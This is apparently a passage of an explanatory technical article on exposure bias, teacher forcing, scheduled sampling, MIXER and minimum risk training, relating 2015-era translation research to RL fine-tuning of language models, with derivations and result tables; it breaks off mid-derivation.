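# Exposure bias and sequence-level training: what they explain about reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

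## What is teacher forcing, and what did researchers think was wrong with it?

Teacher forcing is the standard method of training a neural network to write text. The network receives the opening of a text that somebody else wrote and assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next, then moves one word further along the same text, regardless of what the network would have written. Translation systems of the mid-2010s learned this way, and large language models still do, first on enormous collections of text (pretraining) and then usually on examples of good answers.

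Between 2015 and 2021, researchers in machine translation, summarization and image captioning argued that teacher forcing trains a generator on the wrong inputs and toward the wrong goal. As a remedy, they turned to reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system makes attempts and receives numerical rewards based on their quality. Developers now routinely apply RL to large language models, and it seems to change them in ways that further teacher forcing does not. The earlier criticisms could explain that difference, but researchers disputed them even for translation, so this explanation may be wrong.

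### How a model writes, and how it learns to

A language model takes a prompt $x$ (a German sentence to translate, say) and a prefix (the text written so far), and returns a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens are words or fragments of words. To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The program can draw each token at random according to the probabilities (sampling), take the most likely one each time (greedy decoding), or extend several candidate texts in parallel and choose among them (beam search). Such models are called autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input.

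By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix before it:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix. The equation is exact, so a model that got every next-token probability right would also have the right distribution over whole texts, and the prefixes it generated would look just like human ones. The problem discussed below can arise only because real models get some of these probabilities wrong.

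Maximum likelihood training looks for parameters that make the reference texts probable. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, with one term for each token of the reference text $y^*$:

$$L_{\text{ML}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

The star on the prefix indicates teacher forcing, which means that at every position the model conditions on the reference text, never on its own output. Later papers usually cite Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989) for the technique. Its great attraction is that it takes little computation. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues pointed out in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction* (2016) that the loss splits into separate terms and the model doesn't need to generate anything during training.

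### Wrong prefixes and a word-level loss

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, made two complaints about this recipe.

One problem was that the model learns to continue prefixes from reference text, but in use it has to continue prefixes it generated itself. Suppose the reference translation is "She closed the door quietly". In training, the model predicts "quietly" after "She closed the door". In use, it may have begun "She closed of the", and its training may not have covered what to write after that. The next token is then more likely to be wrong too, and researchers expected such errors to accumulate quickly. They called this mismatch exposure bias, and the term now also covers any harm the mismatch does. Teacher forcing always creates the mismatch, but it takes experiments to find out how much harm results.

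The other complaint was that the training loss scored single words, while researchers judged the finished systems by scores for whole outputs. BLEU, the usual score in translation, takes the shares of an output's n-grams (runs of one to four words) that also occur in a reference. It is essentially the geometric mean of those shares, with a penalty for brevity. For summaries, *ROUGE* (2004) defines a family of measures that count the n-grams and longer word sequences a summary shares with human ones. Ranzato and colleagues used ROUGE-2, the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the output. Neither score is differentiable. A slight change in the parameters either leaves the chosen words the same or replaces a word, so the score stays constant or jumps, and ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize it.

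Norouzi and colleagues put the second complaint more sharply, saying that maximum likelihood treats all wrong outputs as equally wrong. If two models each give the reference translation a probability of 0.5, they have the same loss, about 0.69, even if one puts the remaining probability on a close paraphrase and the other puts it on gibberish. But if a metric gives the reference 1, the paraphrase 0.8 and the gibberish 0, the first model's expected score is 0.9 and the second's is 0.5.

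Scheduled sampling, from the same year, addressed only one of the two complaints. It put some of the model's own words into the prefixes but kept the human targets and the word-level loss. Ranzato and colleagues' own method, MIXER, changed both the prefixes and the loss, so researchers could not tell from its gains alone which complaint was right. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated both complaints to justify another method that changed the prefixes and the loss together.

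### Training on a reward for the whole output

A sequence-level objective scores a complete output. With $r(y)$ as the reward, for instance the BLEU score of $y$, the two losses side by side are:

$$L_{\text{ML}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)]$$

On the left the text is fixed and somebody else wrote it. On the right the sum runs over every text the model could write, weighted by how likely the model is to write it. Nobody can enumerate that sum, but its gradient has a convenient form. The reward does not depend on $\theta$, so only the probability needs differentiating, and since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can replace $\nabla p$ by $p \nabla \log p$:

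$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y) = \sum_y r(y)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[ r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own outputs, so a few samples suffice to estimate it. The reward enters only as a number, and it need not be differentiable. One may also subtract a constant $b$, the baseline, from the reward without changing the average, because $\mathbb{E}[b\, \nabla \log p] = b\, \nabla \sum_y p = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$. With the chain rule put back in, the update for one sampled output is:

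$$\big(r(y) - b\big) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the policy gradient. In RL, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the action is the next token. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this kind of update REINFORCE and proved that on average it moves the parameters in a direction that raises the expected reward. The proof holds for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled output, but Williams reported that in simulations a baseline that tracks recent rewards can greatly speed up learning.

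The update resembles teacher forcing more than its derivation suggests. Ranzato and colleagues showed that the gradient at each position is the maximum likelihood gradient with the sampled word in place of the reference word, multiplied by the reward minus the baseline. When the reward is above the baseline, the update makes the sampled word more likely, as teacher forcing does for the reference word. When the reward is below the baseline, the sign flips and the sampled word becomes less likely.

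### Credit assignment

Suppose a sampled translation receives a reward of 0.3 when the baseline is 0.4. The sequence-level update multiplies the gradient for every token by −0.1, even if only one word was wrong. Working out which tokens raised or lowered the reward is called the credit assignment problem, and it is separate from the two criticisms of teacher forcing made in 2015. Sequence-level training introduces this problem because, unlike teacher forcing, it doesn't give each token its own target.

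Williams found his algorithm especially slow on tasks where a single reward comes at the end. This did not surprise him, because it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". The method is still right on average, because a harmless word appears in both good and bad outputs and the updates to its probability tend to cancel, but this takes many samples. Norouzi and colleagues listed further obstacles: very noisy gradients, a sampling distribution that shifts as the model learns, and rewards so sparse that an untrained model may never produce a good output. Ranzato and colleagues worked with vocabularies of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, and could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time. Every earlier attempt that Norouzi and colleagues knew of had started from a model already trained with maximum likelihood.

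### The two methods in today's training

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is also teacher forcing. A developer further trains a pretrained model on chosen responses, written by people or a stronger model, using the same log-likelihood loss as above. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likens SFT to behaviour cloning, the robotics practice of copying an expert's actions without using any reward.

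RL fine-tuning derives from REINFORCE. The model samples responses, each response is scored by a learned model of human preferences or an automatic check of a mathematical answer, and the update raises or lowers the response's probability. According to Jiang and colleagues, PPO was long the dominant algorithm. It trains a second network to predict rewards and uses the predictions as the baseline. Researchers have recently favoured simpler methods such as GRPO, which compares each response with others to the same prompt, and some groups have gone back to updates very close to REINFORCE. As in the translation era, RL starts from a model that teacher forcing has already made competent.

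SFT can be written as a policy gradient. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026), a paper on combining RL with a teacher model, gives a version in which the text comes from the teacher and every token receives the same credit of +1. This is off-policy training, meaning that the text comes from a source other than the current model, whereas RL on fresh samples is on-policy. Jiang and colleagues also give an on-policy version, in which the implied reward is $1/p_\theta(y \mid x)$ when the model produces the demonstration exactly and zero otherwise. The algebra is correct, but no one could train that way by sampling, because a model would almost never reproduce a long demonstration word for word.

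Exposure bias is still a common argument for RL. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026), which studies answering questions in one language from evidence in another, gives it as a key reason for skipping SFT on the task and going straight to RL, because an early slip into the wrong language changes every later prefix. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so only the task-specific SFT is skipped. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) goes further, claiming that a model's behaviour inevitably degenerates into hallucination on prefixes outside the training data. Both passages apply the reasoning of 2015 to much stronger models, but neither that reasoning nor its persistence shows how much harm exposure bias does.

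### Forward and reverse KL

Much current writing describes the contrast between SFT and RL by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It depends on the order of the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Let $q$ be the target and $p_\theta$ the model. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)$, averages over the target's outputs, while reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q)$, averages over the model's. Suppose the target gives probability 0.5 to each of two good translations and zero to everything else. A model that always produces the first translation has an infinite forward KL, because it gives the second no probability, but its reverse KL is 0.69. A model that gives each good translation 0.4 and some gibberish 0.2 has a forward KL of 0.22 and an infinite reverse KL. Forward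 KL therefore penalizes a model for missing outputs the target produces, and reverse KL penalizes it for producing outputs the target doesn't. Forward KL is usually called "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a cluster of likely outputs.

Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL to the distribution of the demonstrations, because the two quantities differ only by the entropy of the demonstrations, which training cannot change. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) draws the consequence that SFT fits how often the demonstrations do something, without explicitly distinguishing whether it is correct. For RL, the link to reverse KL depends on a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $p_0$:

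$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0) = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) + \beta \log Z, \qquad q(y) = \tfrac{1}{Z}\, p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes $q$ sum to one. The target is thus the starting model reweighted by reward. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, $q$ multiplies the odds of any right answer against any wrong one by $e^{1/\beta}$ and keeps the ratio between the probabilities of any two right answers the same as in the starting model. Norouzi and colleagues reported the same two results in 2016, with an entropy bonus in place of the starting model.

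Forward and reverse KL have the same minimum if the target is the same and the model can match it. In practice the targets differ, because the demonstrations rarely come from the reweighted starting model. The intuition that a mode-covering loss such as forward KL preserves old abilities can also fail. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) simulated a target made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task. When the learner was a single bell curve, reaching a gain of 0.9 on the new task reduced the overlap with the old curve by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, as the intuition predicts. When the learner had two curves, forward KL reduced the overlap by 0.12, while reverse KL left the old curve largely intact. The researchers think the second case is closer to a real language model.

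### Five changes at once

Moving from SFT to RL fine-tuning changes more than the two things Ranzato and colleagues complained about.

| What changes | SFT | RL fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the prefixes | The author of the reference text | The current model |
| Who supplies the targets | The same author, token by token | The model's own samples, with a reward to grade them |
| What the training signal scores | Each token | Usually the whole output |
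| Whether outputs can be pushed down | Only indirectly, as the reference gains probability | Directly, when the reward falls below the baseline |
| What holds the model near its start | Nothing in the loss | Often a KL penalty, and perhaps the habit of training on its own samples |

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compare the SFT and RL losses and highlight two differences: where the outputs come from and whether bad ones are pushed down. They also ran RL without an explicit KL penalty, which removes another difference from the comparison. Other methods make only some of the changes that separate SFT from RL. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the text and a teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains that this method differs from ordinary distillation in its prefixes and from reward-only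 training in its token-level feedback. Chen and colleagues tested SFT on the starting model's own correct answers, which uses self-generated prefixes and a reward for the whole output but never trains against wrong answers. Researchers can use such hybrids to test which of the five changes accounts for the different results of SFT and RL.

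## Does it help to train on the model's own words while keeping the human targets?

Scheduled sampling, an early hybrid of this kind, puts some of the model's own words in the prefixes but keeps the human targets. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* as a simple fix for exposure bias. It raised scores on several tasks, mostly by small amounts, but random noise may account for part of the gain. The method also has a flaw that more data does not fix.

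### A coin flip for every token

Training goes through the reference text from left to right, as in teacher forcing. At each position the training program flips a weighted coin to decide which word to add to the prefix. With probability $\epsilon$ it adds the reference word. Otherwise it adds a word from the model, either a random draw from the model's probabilities or simply the likeliest word. In both cases the target for the next prediction is the next word of the reference. If $\tilde{y}_{<t}$ is the mixed prefix, the loss is:

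$$L_{\text{SS}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, \tilde{y}_{<t})$$

This loss differs from the teacher-forcing loss only in the prefix. At $\epsilon = 1$ the method is teacher forcing, and at $\epsilon = 0$ the model conditions only on its own words, as it does when generating text.

A model that has barely begun training produces nearly random words, so the program starts with $\epsilon$ close to 1 and lowers it as training goes on. Bengio and colleagues proposed three schedules, where $i$ counts training steps and the constants $k$ and $c$ depend on how fast the model learns:

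$$\text{linear: } \epsilon_i = \max(\epsilon_{\min},\, k - ci) \qquad \text{exponential: } \epsilon_i = k^i,\ k<1 \qquad \text{inverse sigmoid: } \epsilon_i = \frac{k}{k + e^{i/k}},\ k \ge 1$$

The linear schedule falls steadily to a floor, and the exponential one falls fastest at the start. The inverse sigmoid stays near 1 for a while and then drops. With $k = 1{,}000$, it is 0.999 at the first step, 0.5 after about 6,900 steps and 0.04 after 10,000. Flipping the coin once per text instead of once per token gave results about as poor as always giving the model its own words.

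The parameters helped choose the sampled word, but the update treats it as a fixed input, so no gradient flows through it. The model therefore learns what to write after a bad word but gets no signal about how much harm the word did later, a signal the policy gradient does provide. Ranzato and colleagues tried to let the gradient through by feeding the model a weighted blend of its most likely words, which varies smoothly with the parameters. In translation this scored 17.77 BLEU against 17.74 for teacher forcing, and it did worse than teacher forcing on summaries and captions.

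### The first results

Bengio and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which reads and writes one word at a time, to caption images. They trained it on 75,000 images and scored its captions with BLEU and CIDEr, which both measure overlap with human captions.

| Words in the training prefix | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Reference words only (teacher forcing) | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| Reference words mixed with the model's (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 92.1 |
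| Reference words mixed with uniformly random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| The model's words only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

A system that used scheduled sampling also came first in that year's captioning challenge on the same collection of images.

Bengio and colleagues added the row with random words because a reviewer for the NeurIPS conference suspected that scheduled sampling might work as a regularizer, meaning anything that keeps a model from memorising its training data. Injecting noise is an old way of doing that. Random words don't resemble what the model would write, so they cannot repair exposure bias in the intended way, but they still produced about a fifth of the gain in BLEU and over half of the gain in CIDEr. The rest presumably came from using the model's own words, although the paper gives no spread over repeated captioning runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

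The gain also depended on the schedule. The researchers told reviewers that CIDEr rose from 89.5 to 92.1 as they made the schedule more aggressive, then fell to 89.6 at the next setting.

Their second task was parsing, in which the model writes out the grammatical structure of a sentence as a string of symbols. Scheduled sampling raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.54 to 88.08. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to reduce overfitting, raised it to 87.0, and the two together reached 88.68. The training set had only 40,000 sentences, so overfitting was a serious problem, and the researchers wrote that it was "unclear" whether sampling had reduced overfitting or repaired the mismatch between training and use. I think reduced overfitting is the more likely explanation, because a sentence usually has one correct parse and the model was nearly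 certain of most symbols, so it would have had few bad prefixes to recover from.

The speech experiment gives much clearer evidence of exposure bias. The model had to label each of about 300 short slices of a recording with the sound it belonged to. The teacher-forced model mislabelled 15.0% of slices in validation recordings, where it saw the true previous labels, but 46.0% in test recordings, where it had only its own. A model that had always trained on its own labels had error rates of 34.6% and 35.8%, respectively. Bengio and colleagues suggested that, because neighbouring slices usually share a label, the teacher-forced model had learned to rely on the previous label and neglect the sound. The other model had learned to use the sound and, in effect, ignore its own earlier output. This removed the mismatch, but only because the recording contains most of what the model needs. A model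 that writes captions or translations has to take account of the words it has already written.

### When the human target no longer fits

Ranzato and colleagues illustrated the method's weakness with the reference "I took a long walk". Suppose the model has written "I took a walk". This sentence is fine and needs only a full stop, but its words no longer line up with the reference. The fifth word of the reference is "walk", so training raises the probability of "walk" and teaches the model to write "I took a walk walk".

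They traced the idea to Data as Demonstrator, a training algorithm for forecasting models, which feed each prediction back in to make the next one. *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) introduced the algorithm, which uses the recorded series to correct the model at every step, and tested it on dynamic systems and moving video textures. The correction makes sense for a system such as a pendulum, because its true position at step five is the right answer whatever the model predicted for step four, but the right fifth word in a sentence depends on the first four.

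When Ranzato and colleagues tested the method, translation scores rose from 17.74 to 20.12 BLEU and captioning scores from 27.8 to 28.16, while summarization scores fell from 13.01 to 12.18 ROUGE-2. They wrote that the effect of the misaligned targets on the output was not well understood.

### Huszár's proof

A training method is consistent if, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it recovers the true distribution of the data. Maximum likelihood is consistent, but Huszár (2015) proved in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model* that scheduled sampling is not.

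His argument needs only texts of two symbols. Let $q$ be the distribution of the human texts. The first symbol has no prefix, so the model learns its distribution correctly. For the second symbol there are two cases. If the program keeps the human first symbol $y_1$, the target follows the correct conditional distribution $q(y_2 \mid y_1)$. If the program replaces it with a symbol from the model, the target still comes from the human text, whose first symbol the model can't see. The target is then unrelated to the prefix and follows $q(y_2)$, the overall frequency of symbols in second place. The best the model can do is to match the average of the two cases:

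$$p_\theta(y_2 \mid y_1) = \epsilon\, q(y_2 \mid y_1) + (1 - \epsilon)\, q(y_2)$$

Suppose half the human texts are AA and half are BB, so the second symbol always matches the first. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the optimal model continues A with A only $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 75\%$ of the time, so a quarter of its texts are AB or BA. With $\epsilon = 0$, the two symbols become independent and that share rises to half. A model that had learned the true distribution would have an infinite loss for any $\epsilon$ below 1, because it gives B no probability after A, and B is sometimes the target there.

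Huszár concluded that scheduled sampling pushes a model toward memorising which words are common at each position, regardless of the words before. A recurrent network could do this by using its memory as a simple counter. Such a model would recover well from mistakes, but only because they would not affect its later predictions. He attributed the original problem to maximum likelihood itself and preferred an objective closer to reverse KL.

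The proof concerns the end point of training, but practical training stops earlier. Huszár guessed that the captioning system had won because its training stopped before convergence, at a point that happened to beat maximum likelihood. The size of the bias also depends on the task. In translation or captioning, both distributions in the formula are conditional on the input $x$, so they are nearly the same when $x$ nearly determines the output. The bias should therefore be small for speech labels and parse trees and larger for captions, where many different sentences are correct. This fits the good speech result and the collapse of captioning to 11.2 BLEU when the model saw only its own words, but not parsing, where the same setting often produced invalid trees. The parsing result seems better explained by the reason Bengio and colleagues gave for captioning, that a model cannot easily learn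 a task from prefixes that are gibberish early in training.

### Later tests on transformers

Researchers soon replaced recurrent networks with transformers, the architecture of today's language models. A transformer conditions directly on every earlier token, and under teacher forcing it trains on all positions of a text at once. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains that scheduled sampling prevents this parallel training, because the program must choose each token of the mixed prefix before the model can produce the next.

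*Scheduled Sampling for Transformers* (Mihaylova and Martins, 2019) uses two passes through the same network. The first pass uses ordinary teacher forcing to predict the word at every position. The program then replaces some reference words with these predictions, and the second pass trains on the mixed text. This only approximates training on text the model generates itself, because each inserted word was predicted from a prefix of reference words. The mixed text therefore never shows one of the model's errors leading to another, which was the original worry about exposure bias.

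Inserting the model's most likely word, the version closest to real use, did badly. Inserting a blend of several likely words did about as well as teacher forcing, although a model never receives such blends as input when it generates text. Backpropagating through the first pass made results worse, with German–English scores between 10.6 and 27.6 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for teacher forcing. Mihaylova and Martins suspected that these runs needed a longer initial period of teacher forcing.

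*Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation* (Lin, Jwalapuram and Joty, 2023) and *Recovery Should Never Deviate from Ground Truth* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2024) later reported small gains with similar two-pass methods. The BLEU scores below can be compared within a row but not between studies.

| Study | Translation | Teacher forcing | Scheduled sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
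| Mihaylova and Martins, likeliest word | German–English | 29.62 | 20.57 |
| Same study, blends | German–English | 29.62 | 29.25 to 29.58 |
| Same study, likeliest word | Japanese–English | 19.46 | 15.13 |
| Same study, blends | Japanese–English | 19.46 | 19.67 to 20.87 |
| Lin and colleagues | English–German | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| Same study | English–French | 42.9 | 43.0 |
| He and colleagues | German–English | 27.57 | 27.78 |
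| Same study | Russian–English | 30.15 | 30.44 |
| Same study | English–Russian | 15.87 | 16.78 |

Starting scheduled sampling from a finished teacher-forced model may explain why He and colleagues avoided the collapse that Mihaylova and Martins saw. In this table, every gain above half a BLEU point comes from a system that scored below 20 with teacher forcing. Ranzato and colleagues' gain of 2.4 points also came from a weak system. BLEU varies too much between languages for this pattern to prove that weak systems gain more, but the results give no reason to expect large gains in strong models.

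He and colleagues also described a side effect of scheduled sampling. It raises the probability of the reference's next word after a wrong word, and if that probability rises far enough, the text containing the error becomes more likely than the reference. Their measurements give little evidence that ordinary scheduled sampling has this effect. They compared each pair of neighbouring reference words with the same pair with its first word replaced by the model's most likely wrong word. In German–English, the altered pair was more likely at 12.7% of positions with scheduled sampling and 12.5% with teacher forcing. The rate did not change for Russian–English, and it fell slightly for English–Russian. In a separate test, adding only a term that rewards recovery from errors lowered German–English by 0.34 BLEU and raised English–Russian by 0.46.

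Huszár's bias should be greatest in open-ended text, because no source sentence constrains the output. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts human text, was 13.4 after teacher forcing and 14.3 after scheduled sampling. This result agrees with the proof but only weakly supports it, because teacher forcing optimises for low perplexity. On prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the two models had almost identical toxicity scores, 0.358 and 0.359.

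### The missing expert

Older work on learning sequences of decisions avoided the misaligned target by working out the right action for the situation the learner had actually reached.

*Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) describes SEARN, an algorithm that trains a policy in rounds. The first policy looks up the best action in the training labels. In each round, the current policy produces a complete output for every training input. At every step of that output, the program tries each possible action, lets the policy finish from there and measures the loss of the result. An action's excess loss is its loss minus the lowest loss among the possible actions at that step. A classifier learns to choose actions with low excess loss, and the next policy uses this classifier some of the time and the old policy otherwise. The rounds continue until the policy rarely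 looks up actions in the labels, and the final version never does.

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) consults an expert instead of trying every action. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) let the learner act, recorded the states it reached and had the expert label each state with the right action. They trained the next policy on all the labeled states collected so far, then repeated the process. A human supplied the correct steering in a racing game, and a near-optimal planning program supplied the moves in Super Mario Bros. The paper also proves bounds on how errors accumulate under this procedure. DAgger can let the expert act part of the time, much as scheduled sampling sometimes returns to the reference word. Unlike scheduled sampling, which keeps the next reference word as the target, DAgger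 has the expert choose the target based on what the learner did, so an expert who saw "I took a walk" would end the sentence.

For some tasks, the expert needs no extra computation. Daumé and colleagues noted that if the task is to label a sequence and the loss counts wrong labels, the best action at position $i$ is always the correct label for that position, whatever the policy did earlier. On such tasks, scheduled sampling uses the same targets as DAgger would, which is another reason for its success on speech. Translation has no such alignment between positions and correct words, so an expert would have to find, for any prefix the model might write, the next word that allows the best finished translation. Ranzato and colleagues considered this generally intractable. SEARN's method of trying every action would need about 200,000 completions for one 20-word sentence with a vocabulary of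 10,000. Human translators could act as the expert, but they would have to correct new output in every round.

Bengio and colleagues gave a different reason for not using SEARN. Their captioning model took about a week to train, and SEARN as published trains a new model each round. One NeurIPS reviewer thought they dismissed SEARN too quickly, because its central idea would also work with continuous training. But a continuously trained version would still have lacked an expert.

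*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) used human targets only after human prefixes, so each target fitted the text before it. It also trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell from the model's internal states and outputs whether the model was reading human text or its own. The model was trained to fool the discriminator by behaving the same way in both cases. On text modelled letter by letter, this improved the score from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character (lower is better) but tripled the training time. On text modelled word by word, it made no difference. Lamb and colleagues accepted Huszár's objection to scheduled sampling but thought scheduled sampling's gains still showed that something in teacher forcing needed fixing.

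Lin and colleagues used the model's own predictions as targets, training it to give the same next-token probabilities after the mixed prefix as it gave after the reference prefix. Together with a new schedule, this reached 30.1 BLEU on English–German, 0.6 more than ordinary scheduled sampling, and cut the toxicity score to 0.286. But these targets, like the human ones, fit the reference prefix rather than the mixed one. After "I took a walk", the model is still trained to predict whatever should follow "I took a long". On-policy distillation later provided better targets by using a teacher model's probabilities after the student's actual prefix. Researchers in 2015 had no teacher of that quality, but they could score a finished output against a reference, which does not require knowing the right next word at any point.

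## How do MIXER and minimum risk training optimise a whole output?

Both methods have the model write complete outputs, score them with a metric such as BLEU, and make the high-scoring outputs more probable. They raised translation scores by several points on the systems of 2015, but similar training soon added less than one point to stronger systems. The overall gains can't show which complaint about teacher forcing was right, but a few comparisons within the papers give better evidence.

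### MIXER works backwards from the last words

MIXER stands for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce, where cross-entropy is another name for the maximum likelihood loss. Training begins with 20 to 25 epochs (passes through the data) of ordinary teacher forcing, after which MIXER uses REINFORCE for the end of each sequence. In the translation task, Ranzato and colleagues limited outputs to 25 words. At this point the model trains with teacher forcing on the first 22 words and samples the last three itself. REINFORCE adjusts the probabilities of those three words according to the score of the finished output. After five epochs the boundary moves back three words, so teacher forcing covers 19 words and REINFORCE covers six. After about eight such stages, REINFORCE covers almost the whole sentence.

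If $s$ is the position of the boundary, the loss at each stage is:

$$L_s(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{s} \log p_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{y_{>s} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, y^*_{\le s})}\big[r(y)\big]$$

A human target therefore follows only a human prefix. If the model writes "I took a walk" and stops, it receives a score for that sentence, whereas scheduled sampling would train it to write "walk" again.

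Plain REINFORCE had failed from a random start because good outputs were too rare, and starting from a teacher-forced model makes them far more common. Ranzato and colleagues reported a perplexity of 50 for a good model on one of their datasets, which is equivalent to choosing among roughly 50 words at each step. The last three words then have about 125,000 plausible combinations, compared with $10^{12}$ for an untrained model choosing among 10,000 words. Mixing REINFORCE with cross-entropy from a random start did not help either, unless the handover was gradual.

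Starting from a model trained with teacher forcing proved more important than MIXER's schedule. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) took fully trained transformers and successfully applied REINFORCE to whole sentences from the outset.

Some recent methods for training large language models use a split similar to MIXER's. *Blending Supervised and Reinforcement Fine-Tuning with Prefix Sampling* (2025) has the model complete a truncated demonstration, and uses RL to train it on both this mixed text and its ordinary attempts. *MOER* (2026) shortens the expert's part during training, keeping it between the whole response and a tenth of it. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026) applies the idea to agents, which continue from a point that a teacher model reached and receive a reward from their environment. A good prefix makes success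 more likely on problems the model would otherwise fail, much as the reference prefix did for MIXER.

### Own prefixes or a better loss?

Ranzato and colleagues compared four training methods on three tasks. They scored summaries with ROUGE-2 and the other outputs with BLEU.

| Training method | Translation | Captioning | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 17.74 | 27.8 | 13.01 |
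| Scheduled sampling (Data as Demonstrator) | 20.12 | 28.16 | 12.18 |
| End-to-end backprop | 17.77 | 26.42 | 12.78 |
| MIXER | 20.73 | 29.16 | 16.22 |

Scheduled sampling keeps the word-level loss, yet in translation it achieved four-fifths of MIXER's gain, which suggests that training on reference prefixes was the main problem. In captioning it achieved about a quarter of MIXER's gain. In summarization it lowered the score by 0.83 points while MIXER raised it by 3.21, which suggests that the word-level loss was the main problem there.

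This comparison is seriously confounded because scheduled sampling's targets don't fit the prefixes it creates. Its score therefore reflects any benefit of training the model on its own words minus the harm of bad targets. Training on the model's own prefixes with suitable targets might have done better on all three tasks. End-to-end backprop gained almost nothing in translation, but this is only weak evidence against exposure bias because its blended words are unlike any input a model gets in use. The paper also doesn't report the spread of scores over repeated runs.

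Training MIXER twice on summarisation, with different rewards, gives a better-controlled comparison. The summaries scored 9.32 BLEU when the reward was BLEU, but only 5.80 when it was ROUGE-2, which is below the 8.16 of teacher forcing. Both models were trained on their own words, so the difference of 3.5 points must come from the reward (or from chance). Training a model on its own words did not by itself improve its score on a metric that was not the reward.

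### Minimum risk training compares a set of candidates

Minimum risk training was already common in the statistical translation systems that preceded neural ones. Shen and colleagues brought it to neural translation. The risk is the expected loss of the model's output:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{y} p_\theta(y \mid x)\, \Delta(y, y^*)$$

In their main experiments, $\Delta$ was the negative BLEU score of the sentence, smoothed so that a short sentence with no matching four-word run doesn't automatically score zero. With $r = -\Delta$, the minimum risk objective is the sequence-level loss that REINFORCE minimises, but the two methods estimate it differently.

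MIXER samples one output at a time. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 translations of each source sentence, added the reference and removed duplicates. They then treated the resulting set $S$ as if it contained every possible translation, and rescaled the probabilities accordingly:

$$Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \tilde{\mathcal{R}}(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, \Delta(y, y^*)$$

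The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly $Q$ favours more probable candidates. Shen and colleagues used 0.005, which makes $Q$ almost flat, so a translation a million times as probable as another gets only 7% more weight. BLEU on the validation set was much lower at $\alpha = 0.1$ than at 0.005, and was also lower at 0.0001. BLEU rose with the number of samples up to about 100.

Writing $\bar{r}$ for the average reward under $Q$, each update follows:

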